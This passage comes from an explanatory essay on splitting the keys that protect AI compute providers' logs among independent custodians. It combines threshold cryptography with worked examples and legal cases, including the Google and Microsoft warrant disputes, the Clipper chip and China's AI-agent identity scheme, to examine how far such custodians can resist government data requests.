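From their share alone, the first custodian knows only that the line passes through height 16 at $x = 1$. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16, and if it were 3, the slope would be 13. For every possible secret $s$ from 0 to 16, exactly one slope fits, $16 - s$, and all 17 slopes were equally likely at the start. The custodian therefore learns nothing about the secret from the share, and a faster computer would not help.

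For a threshold of three, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to pin down. In general a threshold of $t$ needs a polynomial of degree $t - 1$, and any set $S$ of $t$ custodians can recover the secret with the formula

$$f(0) = \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i f(i), \qquad \lambda_i = \prod_{\substack{j \in S \\ j \neq i}} \frac{j}{j - i}$$

For custodians 1 and 2, the weights are $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = -1$, as in the example. A real system would replace the prime 17 with one of about 78 digits.

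### Decrypting without assembling the key

Threshold decryption lets custodians open a log by combining partial results, without ever combining their shares of the private key. If they instead sent their shares to one person, who recovered the key and decrypted the log, that person could also open every other record encrypted to the same key and would become an attractive target for a court order.

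The usual textbook version builds on an encryption scheme that Taher ElGamal published in 1985. The scheme uses a group, which is a set of numbers that can be multiplied and divided without leaving the set, and a starting element $g$ from that group. Raising $g$ to a secret power is easy, but working out the power from the result should be infeasible if the group is large and well chosen.

The custodians' private key is $x$, and custodian $i$ holds the Shamir share $x_i$. Their public key is $Y = g^x$. To encrypt, the provider picks a random group element $M$ and uses a hash of $M$ as the log key. It then chooses a random number $r$ and stores two values:

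$$c_1 = g^r, \qquad c_2 = M \cdot Y^r$$

To open the record, each of $t$ custodians receives $c_1$ and returns a partial result:

$$d_i = c_1^{\,x_i}$$

Combining the partial results with Shamir's weights cancels out the second factor of $c_2$:

$$\prod_{i \in S} d_i^{\,\lambda_i} = c_1^{\,x} = Y^r, \qquad M = \frac{c_2}{Y^r}$$

This example reuses the earlier shares, 16 and 4. All multiplication is modulo 103, and $g = 64$ generates a group of 17 elements. With the private key 11, the public key is $64^{11} = 14$. To encrypt $M = 13$ with $r = 3$, the provider stores $c_1 = 64^3 = 9$ and $c_2 = 13 \cdot 14^3 = 34$. Using their shares only on their own machines, custodian 1 computes $9^{16} = 23$ and custodian 2 computes $9^4 = 72$. Whoever combines the results gets $23^2 / 72 = 66$ and then recovers the message, $34 / 66 = 13$.

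The partial results work for only one record because the provider picks a new $r$ each time. An agency that has opened Monday's record must therefore go back to the custodians for Tuesday's, so each custodian can count the requests and refuse an unusual one. This protection disappears if $t$ custodians hand over their key shares, which is another reason to keep the shares in hardware that cannot export them.

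The custodians must also create the key without anyone seeing it whole. If the provider generated $x$ and distributed the shares, it could keep a copy of $x$. In Cashman's design, the trustees who hold the shares create the key jointly. In the standard procedure, each custodian picks a random polynomial and sends every other custodian one point on it. Each adds up the points it receives, and the total is its share. The private key is the sum of everyone's starting values, which nobody calculates.

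With plain ElGamal, an agency with permission to open one record could get the custodians to help open another that no judge had approved. Anyone can multiply $c_1$ by $g^s$ and $c_2$ by $Y^s$, for any number $s$, and get a pair that looks unrelated to the original but decrypts to the same $M$. The agency could disguise the other record's encrypted key this way and submit it in place of the approved one.

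They could refuse any pair whose hash is missing from the append-only list, but a provider acting under an order could add the disguised pair to the list as a new record. A better defence is for the provider to attach a zero-knowledge proof to each encrypted key, showing that it knew $r$ when it encrypted the key. The proof is tied to the record's date and account. Someone who disguises an old pair does not know the new value of $r$, so they cannot produce the proof.

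### Checking, refreshing and replacing shares

A custodian given a wrong share might not notice until years later, when decryption fails. Paul Feldman described a check in 1987. Whoever creates the line publishes $g$ raised to the secret and $g$ raised to the slope, which in the example are $64^{11} = 14$ and $64^5 = 93$. Custodian $i$ then tests whether

$$g^{f(i)} = g^{11} \cdot (g^5)^i$$

For custodian 2, the left side, $64^4$, and the right side, $14 \cdot 93^2$, both equal 61 modulo 103. A custodian with the wrong share would see a mismatch on the first day. When the custodians create the key jointly, each publishes such values for its own polynomial.

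Custodians can also cheat during decryption by returning a false partial result. The decryption would then produce nonsense, and nobody would know which custodian was responsible. To prevent this, each custodian publishes $g^{x_i}$ when the scheme starts and attaches a short proof to every partial result showing that it used the same $x_i$.

A thief might also copy one custodian's share this year and another's in three years. Refreshing the shares periodically makes the first stolen share useless. The custodians add a random line that passes through zero at $x = 0$, so every share changes while the secret stays the same. With the line $3x$, the shares 16, 4 and 9 become 2, 10 and 1. The first two new shares still give $2 \cdot 2 - 10 = -6 = 11$. But a thief who combined the old share 16 with the new share 10 would get $2 \cdot 16 - 10 = 22 = 5$ instead of 11.

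In practice, each custodian contributes a random line of its own, so none of them knows the total change. The public key stays the same, so the provider doesn't have to re-encrypt the logs. The custodians must erase their old shares. If enough of them kept copies from the same period, whether by accident or under a court order to preserve evidence, those copies would still decrypt all the logs.

Replacing a custodian works similarly. Each of $t$ remaining custodians splits its share into smaller shares, one for each member of the new group, and the members combine what they receive using Shamir's weights. This produces new shares of the same key, and the group can change its size or threshold at the same time. The departing custodian's old share can't be combined with the new ones, but it would still work with other old shares, so erasing those matters here too.

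Refreshing keeps a key safe but doesn't limit how long it can decrypt logs. To limit that, the custodians could create a new joint key each month and destroy its shares when that month's logs are due for deletion. Cashman proposes something similar for petitions that fail to attract enough signatures, with the trustees erasing the shares for that campaign so that any surviving encrypted copies are unreadable. For compute logs, this would make encrypted copies unreadable even on forgotten backup tapes and an agency's own servers. This scheme fails if $t$ custodians secretly keep their shares, and nobody can prove that they haven't.

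### The election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, nullified an election because it could not decrypt the votes. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts, but one trustee, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reproduces the association's statement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

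The society had required all three shares so that no two trustees could secretly read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. After the failure, the society changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. According to DIGIT, it also introduced written procedures for trustees and replaced the one who had lost the key. According to IACR (2025), the second vote ran from 21 November to 20 December.

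The drawback of the new rule, as readers of Schneier's blog quickly pointed out, is that two trustees can now collude. How well it protects against loss depends on how careful the trustees are. If each has a 2% chance of losing a share, and the losses are independent, a scheme that needs all three shares fails 5.9% of the time, while one that needs any two fails 0.12% of the time. Real losses are not fully independent, since trustees may use the same hardware or software and lose their shares to the same fault.

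The society could ask its members to vote again, but a provider cannot rerun last year's workloads to recreate their logs, so losing the key would make the records permanently unreadable. Compute logs would also go unopened for much longer than the ballots in a month-long election, which gives custodians more time to lose their shares without noticing. Custodians could guard against this by decrypting a dummy record every few months and replacing any lost share while enough of the others still work.

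### Sharing whole logs or only their keys

A provider could skip encryption and apply Shamir's method directly to the logs. This would take much more storage, because every share is as long as the original. Suppose the provider of the 20,000 chips stores a 200-byte reading from each chip every minute. Over 30 days, that makes 864 million readings, or 173 gigabytes. With five custodians and a threshold of three, the options compare as follows.

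| Method | Total storage | Stored by each custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Split the whole log into Shamir shares | 864 GB | 173 GB |
| Encrypt the log, spread the ciphertext among the custodians, split the key | 288 GB | 58 GB |
| Encrypt the log, leave the ciphertext with the provider, split the key | 173 GB | 32 bytes |

The middle option uses an error-correcting code to divide the ciphertext into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it. Hugo Krawczyk proposed combining such a code with a split key in 1993. As with full sharing, a provider cannot destroy the evidence by wiping its own disks. If the provider keeps the only copy of the ciphertext, it can delete the logs at any time, leaving the custodians with nothing to decrypt.

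Splitting only the key is still the obvious choice for logs of this size, but the encrypted log keys also take up space. An ElGamal pair takes about 66 bytes with the elliptic curves most modern systems use. One log key per day would add 2 kilobytes over the month, while one per reading would add 57 gigabytes, a third of the size of the log. The number of keys also determines how narrow a disclosure can be. With one key per day, an investigator who needs ten minutes of readings from one chip gets a full day from all 20,000. One key per hour for each group of chips would be a reasonable compromise.

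Full sharing might still be worthwhile for small, very sensitive records, such as customers' identity documents, because its secrecy doesn't rest on any unproven mathematical assumption. An agency that copies encrypted logs today can keep them until someone finds a way to break the encryption. It could then calculate the private key from the public one without any custodian's help.

That risk became less theoretical on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the weakness affects elliptic curve cryptography. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic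 Curve Cryptography* (2026), the flaw is in a weaker version, so a custody scheme built on a stronger curve may be unaffected. The two companies plan to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027.

The newer methods are the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which designed them to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The joint statement says the weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic separately published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a better way for a future quantum computer to attack them, which poses no immediate threat. The other three, according to Martin, support their security.

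A provider designing a custody scheme now should therefore plan for the newer standards, although their decryption is harder to divide among custodians. An ElGamal custodian raises one number to a secret power. Decryption under NIST's main post-quantum standard also includes a check that repeats the encryption, which custodians would have to carry out jointly without revealing the secret. The provider could meanwhile encrypt each log key under both systems, so that an attacker would have to break both. This would not protect logs that an agency had already copied under the old encryption. For the same reason, Cashman advises against storing encrypted personal records on a public ledger, which preserves them for anyone who later obtains the key.

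### Copies, metadata and future records

Custodians can protect only information that the provider has encrypted and does not also hold in another form, such as an invoice. Many countries' tax laws require businesses to keep invoices for years, so a provider there would still have a readable record of who rented the chips and for how many hours. It could leave daily figures and sign-in details off the invoices so that the custodians' keys would still protect them.

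Readable data also tends to spread before anyone encrypts it. Engineers watch live dashboards, monitoring systems send alerts by email, and a crashing program may write its memory to disk. A support ticket may quote a log entry. Deleting the original record leaves these copies in place, and an outsider cannot confirm that the provider found them all.

Encrypted records also need readable labels so that the custodians can find the one a court requests. Larch's log service cannot read website names, but it stores the time of each login and the user's network address unencrypted. A compute log with one entry per job would similarly show when a customer ran jobs. The provider could hide this by writing entries of the same size at fixed intervals, whether or not the customer ran anything.

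The biggest gap concerns records that do not exist yet, because a provider can be ordered to start collecting them. Proton Mail (then ProtonMail), a Swiss email service, encrypts stored messages so that the company cannot read them. In 2021, while French police were investigating a group of climate activists, Swiss authorities ordered the company to collect information about one account. According to Euronews (2021), activists said that the company gave police the network addresses of people who used the group's email address. The company confirmed that it handed over the information under a legally binding request.

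Proton says that it had no chance to appeal and that the order did not affect its encryption, so the police got no messages. It does not keep IP addresses by default, but its servers can see the address of anyone who connects, so it could start recording them when the authorities told it to. Schneier (2021) reports in *ProtonMail Now Keeps IP Logs* that the company then dropped its claim that "we do not keep any IP logs". He later added a correction because the company had not started logging everyone.

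Proton's legal duty to log users depended on the service. Swiss law treated email differently from virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's network address, and according to Proton, the authorities could not compel its VPN service to log anyone. In October 2021, the company won a ruling that email services are not telecommunications providers, which freed it from some duties to retain and hand over data. But *Proton Mail Helped FBI Unmask Anonymous ‘Stop Cop City’ Protester* describes a later case in which the FBI identified an account's owner with information that Proton had given to the Swiss authorities.

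An order to keep readable copies of one customer's new records would work the same way on a compute provider. The custodians would not notice the copying, because it changes neither the encrypted records nor the hashes. They would also have no chance to object, because nobody would ask them for anything.

The provider could make such copying harder by generating and encrypting the records inside confidential computing hardware, which lets the custodians verify what program is running. A government would then have to order a change to the program that the custodians could see, or collect the data before it reached the protected hardware. It could easily collect network addresses this way, because every sign-in passes through the provider's ordinary servers first.

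## Custodians within one company or one country

A court can order a company to collect key shares from its own staff, so five departments of one company are not legally separate custodians, even though the mathematics of splitting a key is the same for them as for five strangers. Unconnected custodians may still answer to the same judges, who can send each of them an order on the same day.

### Three kinds of cloud

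Schwartz (2018), in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, argues that courts and policymakers have paid too little attention to how different clouds store data and who can read it. He describes three models:

- A data shard cloud breaks files into pieces, stores the pieces in several countries and keeps moving them. Google's is the leading example.
- A data localization cloud keeps a customer's data in one country or region.
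- A data trust cloud separates running the machines from reading the data. One company manages the hardware and software, while another, the trustee, has sole control over access. In 2018 only Microsoft offered one, with a German trustee.

The same American warrant, served on the same kind of company, could produce different results in each. The table shows the position before the CLOUD Act of 2018 extended these warrants to data stored abroad.

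| Model | Who could read the data | Result of a US warrant served on the provider | Could the US ask another country for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data shard (Google) | Google's legal team in the United States | Google had to produce everything | No, because nobody knew which country to ask |
| Data localization (Microsoft's Irish emails) | Microsoft staff in Ireland and the United States | Microsoft could withhold the emails | Yes, Ireland |
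| Data trust | The trustee | Probably only encrypted data, though no court had ruled | Yes, the trustee's country |

Constitutional protection also depends on the customer's nationality and the location of the search. Schwartz expects courts to treat the collection of data from a shard cloud as a search inside the United States, which would give American customers the full protection of the Fourth Amendment and most foreign customers none. If agents search a server abroad, even an American's data is protected only by a requirement that the search be reasonable. Appeals courts disagree about what makes a search reasonable. One asks whether the agents obeyed local law, and two others weigh the intrusion against the government's need.

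Split custody most resembles a data trust with several trustees. Schwartz thinks such an arrangement could help against subpoenas, because files in a trust cloud are arguably the customer's records and not the provider's or the trustee's. That argument is weaker for compute logs, because the provider writes them about its own machines for its own billing.

### Google's scattered files

In August 2016, two magistrate judges in Pennsylvania issued warrants for four Google accounts in two criminal investigations. The account holders and the victims lived in the United States. Google produced the data it could confirm was stored in the country and withheld the rest.

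According to Rueter (2017), in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google*, Google's network broke some files into pieces, stored the pieces in different countries, and moved them automatically to improve speed and reliability. A file could move to another country between the day an investigator applied for a warrant and the day Google received it. Only Google's legal investigations team could open customers' messages to answer a warrant, and the whole team worked in the United States.

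Google's lawyer later told the court that, for some files, someone with six out of seven pieces could make out nothing. In effect, these files had a threshold of seven out of seven, although Google had split them for efficiency, not secrecy.

Google routinely handed over files from foreign servers until July 2016, when a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Microsoft did not have to produce emails stored in Ireland. Google then limited its searches to American data centres. It argued that the Stored Communications Act protects privacy, and that a provider invades a customer's privacy at the place where it finds and copies the data. Requiring Google to retrieve files from foreign servers would therefore mean applying the Act abroad, which both sides agreed Congress had not authorised.

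Rueter, the magistrate judge who ruled first, accepted for the sake of argument that the Act was about privacy. But he decided that copying a file to California was not a seizure, because the customer could still use it and Google moved such files all the time without telling anyone. He relied on a 1987 case in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer who copied serial numbers from a stereo had not seized anything. In his view, the search would take place in Pennsylvania, when FBI agents read the files there.

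Scattering the data hurt Google's case. Investigators could not ask a foreign government for help when nobody could say where the files were, and Google had no staff abroad who could open them. When the court asked how else the government could get the data, Google's lawyer suggested that the government work to change the law. Rueter thought Congress could not have intended to put evidence about Americans, in American cases, out of reach.

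Sánchez (2017), in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*, upheld the decision that August with a more direct argument. He held that this part of the Act regulates disclosure, and Google would disclose the files in the United States. Because a warrant under the Act is addressed to a provider rather than a building, it can, like a subpoena, reach any records the provider possesses or controls, wherever they are. Sánchez also doubted that Google did anything abroad, since its employees ran the whole search from California.

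Judges elsewhere agreed. *In the Matter of the Search of Content That Is Stored* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ordered Google to produce everything it could retrieve from the United States. The accounts at issue included two whose emails were stored entirely outside the country. The court noted that an algorithm, not a person, had chosen to store the emails abroad.

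The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Search of Information Associated with [Redacted]@gmail.com* (2017) came closest to addressing split custody. The court reasoned that the pieces of a file were effectively meaningless on their own, and that a file useful to investigators might exist only once Google's headquarters had assembled it. According to SC Magazine, a more senior judge, Beryl Howell, upheld that ruling on 31 July 2017 and wrote that the New York appeals court had "erred".

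The New York decision was the only significant ruling the other way. The court held that the invasion of the customer's privacy would occur in Dublin, where the emails were, even though Microsoft's staff could open them from Washington State. In January 2017 the court's judges split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the decision in place. One of the dissenters, Dennis Jacobs, thought it was not useful to treat the data as located in Ireland. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2018 because the CLOUD Act had made the question moot.

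### Pieces that one company can reassemble

The dispute was about geography. Google never denied that its staff in California could put the files back together, and the judges who ruled against it relied on the agreed fact that its American employees could retrieve the data.

Suppose a compute provider splits a log key among its data centres in five countries, and its security team can retrieve any three shares, which are enough to rebuild the key. A court in the provider's home country would need only one order to headquarters to obtain the key, even though each share is useless alone.

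Giving the shares to subsidiaries would probably not help, because American courts usually find that a parent company controls the records of a subsidiary it wholly owns. A wholly owned subsidiary ran Microsoft's data centre in Dublin, but Microsoft won its case because the emails were stored in Ireland, not because a separate company ran the servers.

Dividing the key among employees has the same weakness. Many companies require two or three employees to approve the use of an important key, which protects well against a thief or a dishonest engineer. But a court order binds the whole company. Managers must take reasonable steps to comply, including telling employees to use their shares of the key, and a judge can hold the company in contempt if they don't.

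The Google rulings do not settle what happens when a company cannot reassemble the pieces because it has given them to outsiders and has no right to demand them back. The agency would then have to seek the pieces from those outsiders.

### Several custodians, one legal system

If the outside custodians are all in one country, a judge who finds good reason to open a log will usually find that the same reason applies to each of them. Adding custodians therefore creates more paperwork but doesn't raise the legal standard for opening the log.

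A low threshold also lets the agency choose whom to ask. With five custodians and a threshold of three, it can ignore the two most likely to object. Blocking access takes $n - t + 1$ custodians, in this case three. If each had a 20% chance of resisting successfully, and the outcomes were independent, they would block access only 6% of the time. If all five shares were necessary, one successful refusal would be enough, and they would block access 67% of the time. But losing a single share would then make the records unrecoverable, which is how the cryptographers' association lost its election results.

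Those figures are illustrative, and real outcomes would not be independent, because custodians in one country would raise similar objections under the same statutes. If a higher court ruled against the first custodian, that ruling would probably decide the other cases too.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to divide keys between two of its own agencies in the 1990s. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting police listen in with legal authority. Each chip contained its own 80-bit key. The government would keep two components of that key, which produced the whole only when combined:

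$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ, so 0110 $\oplus$ 1101 = 1011. NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, would hold one component, and an office of the Treasury Department would hold the other.

During a call, the chip sent a short field along with the encrypted speech. The field contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police conducting a wiretap would read the serial number and certify to both agencies that they had legal authority. Each agency would then release its component.

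Once police had combined the components, they could decrypt every call they had recorded from that chip, including calls outside the period the court had approved. The rules required police to give up the key when their authority ended, but the encryption did not enforce this. In the threshold decryption described earlier, custodians would avoid this problem by keeping their shares and decrypting one record at a time.

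Critics doubted that the two agencies were meaningfully independent. Both were in the executive branch and answered to the same president as the FBI. The Treasury had its own investigators at the time, including the Secret Service and the Customs Service. NIST had adopted the chip as a federal standard and relied on the NSA's expertise in cryptography.

The agencies would also receive only a certificate that legal authority existed, with no information about whether the wiretap was justified. The Justice Department's procedures gave no rights to the people under surveillance, so a defendant could not have evidence thrown out on the grounds that an agency had released its component improperly. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that a future system should allow private organisations to hold keys.

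That year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to evade the scheme. The receiving chip checked the extra field with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts. The call would then go through with a field that was useless to police. A compute provider could similarly seal a meaningless string in place of a log key, and custodians would not notice until they tried to open the record. Opening a few real records at random, with the customers' consent, would help catch this.

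Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years, so we don't know whether either agency would ever have refused a request.

### China's split agent identities

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent division between two agencies of one state. China's national identity system for AI agents links each agent to a legally responsible person without revealing that person to the businesses the agent deals with. Several of the researchers work for institutions that help run the system. They wrote before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so they describe a design and give no results from its use.

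Registration works as follows:

1. A person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check.
2. The ministry's service gives the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number for that person but no name.
3. The center links the number to the public key of each agent that the person registers.
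4. The agent receives a credential which shows businesses that a verified person is behind it. They can keep a record of each call it makes.

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the center to provide the reference number and then compels the ministry to say whose number it is, because neither agency alone can identify the person.

This arrangement consists of two disclosures, one after the other, and only law and policy guard against an improper request. He and colleagues write that it is not "a threshold or co-signature scheme". They acknowledge that an authority able to compel both agencies can identify the person, and that Chinese authorities can lawfully do so.

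The two halves also reveal more than shares of a key would. The center can see that twenty agents belong to one person and build a profile of what they do, and one answer from the ministry would then give it that person's name.

The team thinks two agencies are still better than one database. A hacker or a corrupt official at either would get only half the link, and an authority that abuses its power leaves records in two places. The second advantage is limited because no oversight body can currently combine the two sets of records, the agencies do not tell people when they are traced, and both sets stay with the government whose conduct they would expose.

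He and his colleagues admit that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better. They chose not to build one partly because it would mean redesigning the national identity service. They add that the state would in practice appoint the holders of the shares. Any national scheme for compute logs would have the same problem, because cryptography cannot make custodians independent of whoever appointed them, even if it guarantees that three of them take part.

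### Why some route to tracing may be necessary

The team argues that victims need tracing. If an AI agent commits fraud, monitoring it closely may show exactly what it did, a bad reputation may warn others, and restrictions may stop the next attempt, but none of these gives the victim anyone to sue. The team concludes that when an agent's actions have legal consequences, there must be a reliable way to trace them to a specific person, because a system that never allows tracing would give wrongdoers immunity.

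They also argue that governments will not accept anything less. Banks everywhere must identify their customers, and no major jurisdiction allows large-scale untraceable financial activity. If some form of lawful access is unavoidable, designers can only decide how hard it should be to use.

There are good objections, several of which the paper raises. A fraudster can pay someone else to register, so that the trace leads to the wrong person. The authorities may come to use powers meant for serious crimes for minor ones. Victims can't trace an agent on their own, so they depend entirely on the authorities.

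The argument supports keeping a way to open compute logs, but it does not show that the government should hold the pieces. Invoices usually name the customer, so investigators would open a sealed log mostly to learn what the customer ran and when.

He and colleagues propose choosing the custodian according to whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. If the greater danger is companies, it may be reasonable for the state to hold the identifying information, provided that courts effectively restrain it. If the greater danger is the state, people should control the information themselves. A scheme meant to limit government data requests responds to the second danger, so dividing the shares between two ministries would be a poor choice.

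### What a trustee owes its beneficiaries

Custodians outside government could take on a legal duty to protect customers. In a 2019 article, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts based on the law that governs trustees of money and property. People would pool their legal rights over personal data, such as the rights to see it, move it or have it erased, and a trustee would exercise those rights for them. People could choose among many trusts with different aims and switch between them.

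A trustee owes its duties to the beneficiaries, who here are the people who pooled their rights. It must be loyal to them alone, take proper care, treat them fairly and follow the terms of the trust. If it fails, they can ask a court to enforce the terms or replace it. An ordinary contractor owes only what its contract requires and can usually put its own interests first.

This idea would have to be adapted for compute logs because most compute customers are companies, which do not have the data protection rights that Delacroix and Lawrence wanted people to pool. The provider would have to give customers other rights by contract, such as a right to keep their logs sealed except in listed circumstances. The customers would also have to be the beneficiaries, because if the provider were the beneficiary and could direct the trustee, a court might decide that the provider still controlled the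 logs.

Loyalty to customers could also make it hard for a trustee to help investigators who suspect one of them. The trust would therefore need terms that allow the trustee to open a log against a customer's wishes in specified cases, such as after a serious accident.

These duties do not let a trustee refuse a valid order. Trust law does not require anyone to disobey a court, and a promise of confidentiality does not by itself create a legal privilege, though a lawyer-client relationship can. Like any other recipient, the trustee can object that an order is invalid, too broad or unduly burdensome, but its duties may require it to raise a good objection that a commercial supplier would skip to save money. It can normally recover reasonable legal costs from any assets the trust holds. It would also breach its duties by volunteering a share to an official who had no order.

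A non-disclosure order makes that duty more important, because customers cannot contest a demand they don't know about. The trustee may be the only party able to object on their behalf.

An objection can narrow a government request even if it does not defeat it, as a dispute at Boston College shows. The college held recorded interviews with participants in the Northern Ireland conflict, whom the interviewers had promised secrecy until death. In 2011 the US government, acting on a British request, issued subpoenas for some of the interviews. The courts did not accept that the promise defeated the subpoenas, but in 2013 an appeals court cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from the 85 ordered by a lower court to 11.

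The appeals court could narrow the order because judges could read the interviews and decide which were relevant. A custodian of a log key sees only encrypted data, so it could object that an order covered too many accounts or too long a period, but it could not identify which records were irrelevant.

### Courts, universities, charities and companies

A court is more independent of the police than most other custodians, and it already keeps sealed files. Its share would add little protection when investigators need a warrant anyway, since a judge who had just approved the warrant would be unlikely to refuse to help carry it out. The share would matter more for subpoenas and national security letters, because an agency would have to persuade a judge in every case before it could open a log.

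The US Constitution limits federal courts mainly to deciding disputes, so Congress would probably have to create this role and define it carefully. Courts also may not be good at protecting secrets from hackers. In August 2025 the federal judiciary announced that it was strengthening its electronic filing system after sophisticated attacks.

Universities have cryptographers, and many have existed for longer than any cloud company, but they depend on governments for money. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected its demands on admissions, hiring and other matters. A university under that kind of pressure might be reluctant to fight a government request for a stranger's compute log. Universities also rent compute, so some would be guarding logs about their own researchers.

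Civil-society groups have the strongest motive to resist data requests. In 2007 the FBI sent a national security letter seeking information about a user of the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. The Archive sued with help from two civil liberties organisations, and the FBI withdrew the letter the following year. But a small charity may run out of money or lose the one employee who understands the equipment. Investigators may also suspect that a group that campaigns against surveillance would obstruct even a well-founded request.

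Commercial custodians can offer secure hardware and staff on call at all hours, but they have less reason to spend money on a legal fight, especially if the government is also a customer. Lavabit, a small encrypted email company, was an exception. In 2013 the FBI wanted the key that protected all of its users' traffic in order to monitor one account. The owner resisted, and a judge held him and the company in contempt and fined them $5,000 a day. He gave up the key within days and then closed the service. If a custodian closed in protest, its share would no longer be available.

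Hiring a law firm as a custodian would not solve the problem. American lawyers can keep a client's request for legal advice confidential, but a client cannot protect an existing document just by giving it to a lawyer. A court would probably treat a key share the same way.

A mixed group would at least avoid having every custodian fail for the same reason. Suppose the five are a court, a university, a charity and two companies, with a threshold of three. An agency could approach the university and the two companies and never deal with the court or the charity. To prevent this, the designers could split the private key $x$ in two stages:

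$$x = x_{\text{court}} + x_{\text{others}}$$

The court would hold the first part, and the other four would hold Shamir shares of the second, with a threshold of two. Every disclosure would then need the court and any two of the others. The court would have to keep a secure backup, because losing its part would make every log permanently unreadable.

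## Custodians in several countries

A court can enforce an order only against people and property it can reach. If five custodians in five countries each hold one key share, and opening a log takes three shares, an order from one country should produce only one. Investigators would then need help from authorities in two other countries, each applying its own law.

A government cannot open a log with its own orders if it can compel fewer than $t$ custodians. It may still be able to compel a custodian whose servers are abroad. For example, a Swiss foundation with an office in New York has staff and a bank account that an American judge can reach. The provider must also have no right to demand the shares from the custodians, because otherwise a government could open the log by ordering the provider to collect them.

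### Data havens

The idea is older than cloud computing. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists who wanted to limit state power with cryptography, discussed "data havens", computers that would store files out of reach of hostile authorities. One mailing list member suggested that havens in separate jurisdictions could each hold part of the data and ignore most authorities. In January 1995, Corgan replied in *Re: Another problem w/Data Havens* that secret sharing would suit this well. No haven could recover the original from its own piece, and spare pieces would keep the data recoverable if a government shut down one haven.

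Corgan was mainly interested in deniability, meaning that an operator could truthfully say it did not know what it was storing. A custodian of compute logs could not use that defence, because both it and the government would know what its share was for.

The idea came up again in 2019, when Henry Baker wrote on a cryptography mailing list that he had long recommended spreading shares over countries chosen to make warrants, extradition and physical coercion less likely to succeed. He was surprised that nobody seemed to do it, and guessed that it was hard to find enough countries with cloud companies other than Amazon and Microsoft. Stanley (2019) replied in *Shamir's secret sharing* that independent firms in more than 20 countries sold cloud services based on the same open-source software, OpenStack. Stanley kept his own systems with providers in Australia, Canada and Poland.

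Stanley's solution avoids a shared owner but introduces shared software. His choice of countries also shows how hard it is to find independent ones, because Australia and Canada belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States.

### Asking another country for a share

Governments usually get evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance treaties. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* explains that the country receiving a request handles it under its own domestic law. A foreign custodian would therefore receive an order from its own courts, which it could not dismiss as foreign. The process is slow. A panel advising President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

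A government that wants data quickly may instead send an order directly to a custodian that does business on its territory. If the custodian's home country forbids disclosure, American courts weigh the two countries' interests, an approach known as comity. The legal scholar Andrew Woods thinks comity can settle most disputes over cloud data case by case. Jennifer Daskal, also a legal scholar, worries that countries will demand data from anywhere without regard for each other's interests, and prefers agreements among like-minded states.

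Under EU data protection law, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the law allows for transfers on other legal grounds. It is unclear whether this rule would protect a key share, which is a 32-byte random number and by itself contains no information about anyone. A foreign judge might also think that a country such as Germany had little interest in protecting it.

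### Microsoft's German cloud

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in 2013, many customers outside the United States looked for clouds that American agencies could not reach. In November 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud with an outside trustee, the Deutsche Telekom subsidiary T-Systems. This is the leading example of what Schwartz calls a data trust. Deutsche Telekom advertised that the data would stay exclusively in Germany, and Microsoft promoted the arrangement to public safety agencies, which also wanted control of their data.

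Customers signed an amendment to their Microsoft contract that let T-Systems act as data trustee, according to Deutsche Telekom. Microsoft could see customer data only if T-Systems or the customer allowed it. T-Systems also answered every outside request for data, including those from governments.

Microsoft supplied the network and its software, but T-Systems held the encryption keys and controlled entry to the data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. As *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* describes it, Microsoft's engineers had to follow four steps if maintenance might expose customer data:

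1. They asked T-Systems for access.
2. T-Systems checked the request.
3. They worked under supervision, on one specific service, for only as long as the job took.
4. T-Systems ended their access.

However, the trust had only one trustee, so a German court needed to issue only one order. The trust moved control of the data from the United States to Germany but did not divide that control between countries.

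The trust also protected what customers stored, as distinct from Microsoft's records about those customers. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2015) expected Microsoft to build, pay for and operate the data centres, and presumably to bill for their use. Microsoft therefore probably still held the kind of usage records that a compute log contains.

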